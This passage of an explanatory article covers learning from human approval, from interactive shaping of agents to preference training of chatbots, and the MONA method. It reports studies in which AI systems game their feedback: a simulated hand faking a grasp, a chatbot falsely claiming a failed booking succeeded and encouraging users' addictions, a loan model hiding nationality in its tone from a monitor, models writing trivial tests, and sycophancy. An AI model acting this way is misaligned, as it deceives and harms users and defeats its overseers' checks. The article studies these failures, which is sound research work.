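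The way the software measured uncertainty may explain the drop. Any feedback lowered the bar on the graph, whichever key the trainer pressed, so a trainer could make the graph look better without judging the placement carefully. Li and colleagues tested this idea by adding random feedback to the first group's recorded sessions, at a quarter of the moments when trainers had given none. Agents trained on the altered records performed about as badly as those in the uncertainty group. Careless feedback could therefore have caused the drop, but the test does not show that it did. Lack of time is a less likely cause, because trainers could slow the falling pieces or pause the game, according to *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, an earlier report on the experiment by Li, Hung and colleagues.

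Li and colleagues summarise the result as "you get what you measure". Their performance graph was safe to show because it measured what the researchers wanted from the agent. If only the trainer knows the goal, the software cannot calculate a score to display.

A robot can signal its intended next action, so that a trainer can compare it with what they want. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, with a virtual character and with a robot that looked towards its intended action. These signals could improve people's teaching and their understanding of what the robot had learned. The participants taught by demonstration, but Knox and colleagues proposed similar signals for teaching by approval.

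### Can trainers tell whether their feedback helped?

A trainer who can't read code has to judge from examples whether the agent has improved. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied how well people do this. Its 280 participants worked with an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent and marked the actions they would have changed. The program then chose the policy that best matched those corrections from a set trained in advance.

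These updates often failed to help. In a group that received every update automatically, 74% of updates improved the agent's score on the board where the participant had given feedback. Only 65% improved its average score across 18 different boards.

The other participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. Some saw them on the board they had just corrected. When an update made the agent worse across the 18 boards, these people chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance. This was probably because the program had picked the new policy to fit their corrections on that board, so it tended to look good there. Participants who instead saw the board on which the two policies' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

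People who saw the familiar board rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, but it was much worse at revealing harmful updates. How well trainers feel they understand a change is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent has improved.

A person training a TAMER agent mostly sees the situations they have just been correcting, which puts them in a similar position to the people who saw the familiar board. The better method is hard to copy because the program found the most revealing board by calculating both policies' scores from a coded reward, which doesn't exist when only the trainer knows the goal. A program could instead look for situations in which the old and new policies act differently, but many of those differences might not matter to the trainer.

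### Should the robot ask for feedback?

Users may not know when their feedback would be useful, so a robot could ask for it. The October 2026 review includes a virtual-reality experiment on this with 44 people, who sorted crates in a workshop while a robot carried the crates to and from them. They gave a thumbs up or down on whether the robot kept enough distance from others. For 21 people, the feedback prompt appeared after every third crate the robot took to a conveyor belt. The other 23 could open it whenever they liked.

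People gave an average of 9.2 responses when the system asked for feedback and 5.2 when they volunteered it, with no credible difference in mental workload. But the volunteered feedback was much more closely related to how safe people later said they had felt. When the system asked, 93% of the responses were positive, compared with 78% of the volunteered ones.

The timing of the questions probably contributed to this difference. They appeared just after the robot completed a delivery, which may have encouraged positive answers, while volunteers could respond as soon as the robot came too close. Asking after every near miss might produce more informative answers than asking on a schedule.

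A robot that waits for volunteered feedback would learn nothing from people who give none, and the researchers excluded four such people. The participants worked at the institute that ran the study. No robot learned from their responses, so the experiment doesn't show which method would train a better robot. Sessions lasted at most 15 minutes, too short to show whether people would tire of the questions. Bignold and colleagues describe earlier studies in which a stream of questions bored and frustrated teachers, some of whom said they began to "turn their brain off".

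### Who chose the goal?

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as correct. Solomon and colleagues told participants how many points each ball was worth, and the virtual-reality study asked only about distance. GUIDE's 50 participants, who had no training in the algorithm, also taught tasks with fixed goals. Nexi's trainer chose freely among behaviours, but he had designed the algorithm.

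Fixed goals make it possible to score the agents, but because of them the experiments mostly show that people without technical training can help an agent reach a known goal. They provide much less evidence about whether these people can specify a goal of their own. Cobot is the clearest exception, since its users rewarded whatever they enjoyed, but it learned almost nothing about what most of them wanted.

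### A robot that carries the laundry

Suppose a wheeled household robot carries a laundry basket. It can turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. Someone wants it to wait about an arm's length away while they fill the basket. Its features are the person's distance and direction.

To keep a conversational distance, a robot needs only four lessons: turn left if the person is to the left, turn right if they are to the right, move forward if they are straight ahead but far away, and stay still if they are straight ahead and close. At first, the robot predicts the same reward for every action. If the trainer punishes each mistake once, the robot makes zero, one, two or three mistakes before it finds the right action, each with equal probability. That averages 1.5 mistakes per lesson, or six in total. The robot can then keep the right distance in any room, because its features describe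 where the person is, not where the walls are. Real training would take longer, since situations blend into each other and the robot credits some feedback to the wrong action. Nexi needed 9.5 minutes of active training to learn this behaviour.

Suppose the same person wants the robot to take the basket to the washing machine, and a designer has added the robot's position and heading in the home as features. If the route has 12 places where the robot must choose an action, the same calculation gives an average of 18 mistakes, even if the robot returns to the route after each one. The trainer has to follow the robot and correct it at every turn. If someone then leaves a pushchair in the hall, the robot has had no training on the way round it, and the trainer has to teach each new turn separately.

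This is a drawback of a myopic agent. An agent that looked ahead could learn mainly from a reward at the washing machine, but it would need a map or time to explore. If the robot has a map, the person could mark the washing machine on it, which requires no programming and much less work than giving approval.

Approval can also fail when the trainer knows exactly what they want. If the person punishes the robot for driving across a wet patch of kitchen floor, but the robot has no feature for wetness, it will learn to avoid that part of the kitchen even when the floor is dry. More punishment won't help until someone who can program adds a way to detect water.

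## Does an agent trained on approval do the task, or only what pleases the trainer?

An agent trained on approval learns to do whatever earns approval, which is the same as doing the task only if the trainer can tell good behaviour from bad. The laundry robot couldn't detect the wet floor that its trainer cared about, but trainers miss things too. Suppose the robot reaches the washing machine sooner by taking a corner so sharply that a sock falls behind a cupboard. If the trainer sees only a quick delivery and praises it, the robot learns to take the corner sharply. No learning algorithm can correct this from the trainer's feedback, because the robot gets the same praise whether or not it loses the sock.

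Trainers also misjudge behaviour whose bad effects appear only after they have given their feedback. Both problems get worse as the agent gets better at finding what earns approval. An agent that learns for 15 minutes while someone watches probably won't stumble on bad behaviour that looks good, but one that practises for thousands of hours may well find it and then have no reason to do anything else.

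### The hand that only appeared to grasp

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to use human feedback to train agents that need thousands of hours of practice, far more than any trainer could watch. Instead of scoring the agent live, people watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the one they preferred, called them equal or declined to compare them. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward. Both ran while the comparisons continued, so people kept judging the agent's latest behaviour.

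Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. The network learned much more from short clips than from single frames. Zhang and colleagues add that comparisons suit robots with many joints and unfamiliar bodies, because it is hard to judge whether any single movement of such a robot is good.

Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours during that time. The researchers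 then spent two hours writing a reward function for the task, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

The standard coded rewards for the robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Someone watching a clip can't see torque, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty in advance. This made the comparison with human feedback fair, but on a real robot it would leave the agent with no reason to avoid straining its motors.

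In another task, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to block the camera's view of the object instead. This looked like a grasp on screen, so the evaluators' choices rewarded both behaviours. Nothing suggests that the agent had any notion of fooling people. OpenAI could solve the problem only because someone had noticed it. The researchers drew thick white lines in the scene to help people judge depth. As with the alarm for the robot Nexi, they gave people better information and kept the algorithm.

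A reward model can also go wrong when people stop giving feedback. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent in the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never tried to score, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the game from the early clips.

### From judging moves to judging replies

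Developers use a similar method to train chatbots. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, then learns from example replies in a stage called *supervised fine-tuning*. In *preference training*, people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated replies more likely. Some newer methods learn from these comparisons without a separate reward model.

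| | Interactive shaping with TAMER | Comparing clips | Preference training of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| When people judge | While the agent acts | From recordings, throughout training | From written replies, usually before reinforcement learning begins |
| What they judge | About a second of behaviour | Two clips of one or two seconds | Two complete replies |
| Signal | A positive or negative number | A choice | A choice |
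| Future reward | Ignored | Added up | Ignored after the current reply |

Judging complete replies removes the problem of delay, because each judgement is attached to a specific reply. It also gives the person time to think. But a long reply may contain one false sentence among many good ones, and a single choice doesn't show which part decided it. If people finish judging before reinforcement learning begins, they can't respond, as a TAMER trainer can, when the model finds a new way to earn reward.

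A chatbot trained this way is myopic from one reply to the next, but not within a reply. It writes each reply in small pieces of text called tokens. In the method that Knox and colleagues describe, every token gets a reward of 0 except the last, which gets the reward for the whole reply. Early tokens therefore get credit for how the reply turns out.

### A learned advantage mistaken for reward

Knox and colleagues doubt that these systems learn a reward from comparisons. The usual formula assumes that people prefer the clip in which the agent collected more reward. Suppose the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. The agent loses 2 points in both clips, so the formula predicts that people will choose at random. But nearly everyone would choose the clip where the agent gets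 closer.

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by *regret*, the future reward that the agent's choices have lost. The two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The two steps away have a regret of 4, since the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. Regret is the negative of the advantage measured against the best possible policy, whereas COACH measures advantage against the agent's current policy. In earlier work, Knox and others found that regret predicted people's choices better than accumulated reward did.

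If people do choose by regret, a network trained on their choices learns something close to this optimal advantage, whatever its designers call it. Using a perfect advantage as a reward would do little harm. The best action in every state earns exactly 0 and all others earn less, so the same actions are best at every discount factor and planning ahead wastes computation. But a learned advantage contains errors, which can create a positive circuit if they raise the best actions in a few neighbouring states slightly above 0.

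This also offers a justification for ignoring future replies when training chatbots. A discount factor of 0 is arbitrary if the learned number is a reward, but if it is an advantage, the highest-rated reply is the right one, because the rater has already taken the rest of the conversation into account. TAMER makes the same assumption about its trainers. But interpreting people's choices this way doesn't improve their foresight. A reply that pleases someone now and misleads them later will get a high rating from anyone who doesn't foresee the harm.

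### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons bring chatbot training closer to interactive shaping. A user judges a single reply during the conversation, without comparing it with another. But most users are trying to get something done rather than teach, and the developer pools everyone's feedback.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

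The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. This is a developer's early assessment of its own product. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

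The same kind of feedback also misled OpenAI when it checked the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but a trial with a small number of users went well, and OpenAI sided with the users. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, so it would not detect flattery if users liked it.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested whether users reward agreement. They compared four versions of one model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. Almost 400 people each used one version, either to discuss policy questions or to get feedback on emails they had written. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version stuck to the truth 81.9% of the time, the one without special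 instructions 59.6%, and the most sycophantic one 8.7%.

Participants found the accurate version significantly less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and rated the sycophantic versions about the same as the ordinary one. Training on ratings like these would push a model away from accuracy, and wouldn't stop it falling from 59.6% to 8.7%. However, participants weren't rating those factual answers. They were rating answers to policy questions, which have no agreed answers, and the accurate version may have lost points for its tone.

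### How much of the flattery comes from approval?

Most sycophancy may start before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, each model's sycophancy score on all three benchmarks was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's score on a benchmark of social flattery rose from 52.9% to 83.9% before preference training, which raised it only to 87.9%.

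Earlier evidence is mixed on whether training on approval causes sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports that one group found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but that the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's models. It also cites evidence that preference datasets reward flattery.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which preference training makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor that depends on its reward:

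$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before preference training, and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high reward. For example, suppose a user states a false belief, and the model starts out agreeing 30% of the time and correcting the user 70% of the time. Suppose also that people have a slight bias, and prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons. The reward model then scores agreement about 0.41 higher, which multiplies the odds of agreeing by $1.5^\beta$:

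| Strength of optimisation, β | Chance that the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

Strong optimisation thus turns a slight human bias into near-certain agreement. If people had preferred the correction by the same margin, the same training would have made agreement rarer. The result also depends on how often the model agreed at first, since one that started at only 0.1% would still agree less than 1% of the time at $\beta = 5$.

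This helps to reconcile the two sets of findings. Preference training amplifies a tendency to flatter that earlier stages have created when the people or datasets behind it favour agreement. Yang and colleagues studied models that learned from fixed sets of comparisons, which apparently contained little such bias or didn't change the models much. Their results don't show that it is safe to train a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the people it is talking to. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its starting level, which would leave the existing sycophancy in place.

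### Manipulation learned from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a chatbot on thumbs up and thumbs down from users, who were simulated by other language models. The chatbot had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well at first.

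In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see this and tended to give a thumbs down when told about it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, people resisting an addiction or another harmful urge talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist, and gave a thumbs up if it supported the urge. They gave this feedback before the harm appeared, and the chatbot learned to encourage the urges.

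Not every real user would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a user population in which only 2% did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. A paid evaluator is harder to exploit in this way, because the model normally knows nothing about the person who will judge its reply.

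Common safeguards worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. They did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests had barely detected the problem. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but training still rewarded behaviour that looked acceptable to the filter, and the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by mentioning bad weather.

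All the users in the experiments were simulated, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore don't show how often real users do this, but they do show that training can lead an agent to find such users even if there are only a few. Better optimisation may make the problem worse. The conversations had only one or two turns because the training method became unstable over longer ones.

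### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

An agent that looks ahead has further ways to earn undeserved approval, because it can use one action to influence how people judge the next. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to remove this incentive. *MONA* stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, and its developers work at Google DeepMind. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

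$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. There is no term for the agent's own future reward, so the agent gains nothing from a plan unless each step already looks sensible to the overseer.

TAMER has the same structure, with a myopic agent and a trainer who thinks ahead. Knox and Stone recommended this structure because agents with a discount factor of 0 learned more reliably, while Farquhar and colleagues want to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. Their overseer also needn't respond within a second, and they suggest that judging a single step could take an entire research project.

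They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- **Writing code:** A language model wrote tests for a program and earned reward if the tests were correct. It then wrote the program and earned reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. The MONA model earned less of the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
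- **Judging loan applications:** A model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't notice. The MONA model ignored nationality.
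- **Pushing boxes:** An agent on a small grid earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ended the episode once it saw a box go in. An agent that looked far enough ahead pushed one box in front of the camera and then scored with both. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

In the loan experiment, the researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so it rewarded mentions of nationality. The results hardly changed. The benefit came from making the model myopic, and the experiment provides little evidence about how good an overseer's approval has to be.

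### What MONA can't prevent, and what it costs

Under MONA, an agent can still earn undeserved approval for a single action. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, since a flattering reply can earn a high rating immediately. The chatbot that encouraged addictions in one reply would have learned to do so under MONA too, if its users had supplied the approval. The agent also has an incentive to make its current action look better to the overseer than it is.

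The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers approved each rewritten application according to the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made from it. The model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, this time to influence the copy. MONA therefore conflicts with a common remedy for sycophancy, giving people more information about consequences before they judge, as in OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Later feedback can expose a flattering reply, but it also rewards any hidden strategy that leads to a good-looking result. Farquhar and colleagues would rather keep approval independent of results and address sycophancy in other ways.

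The drawback is that a MONA agent can't learn good plans that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first took the move for a blunder and later thought it brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking people could usually still detect and correct. They developed it for more capable systems.

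In the box-pushing experiments, the researchers computed the approval from a policy they already knew to be good. A real overseer won't have one. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced this perfect approval with the predictions of simple models trained on examples of intended and hacked behaviour:

| Training | Blocked the camera to score twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
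| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released. In the third, the agent never cheated, but it usually failed at the task and could barely push a box, so it had little opportunity to block the camera with one. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. With longer training, it might have learned either to do the task or to cheat.
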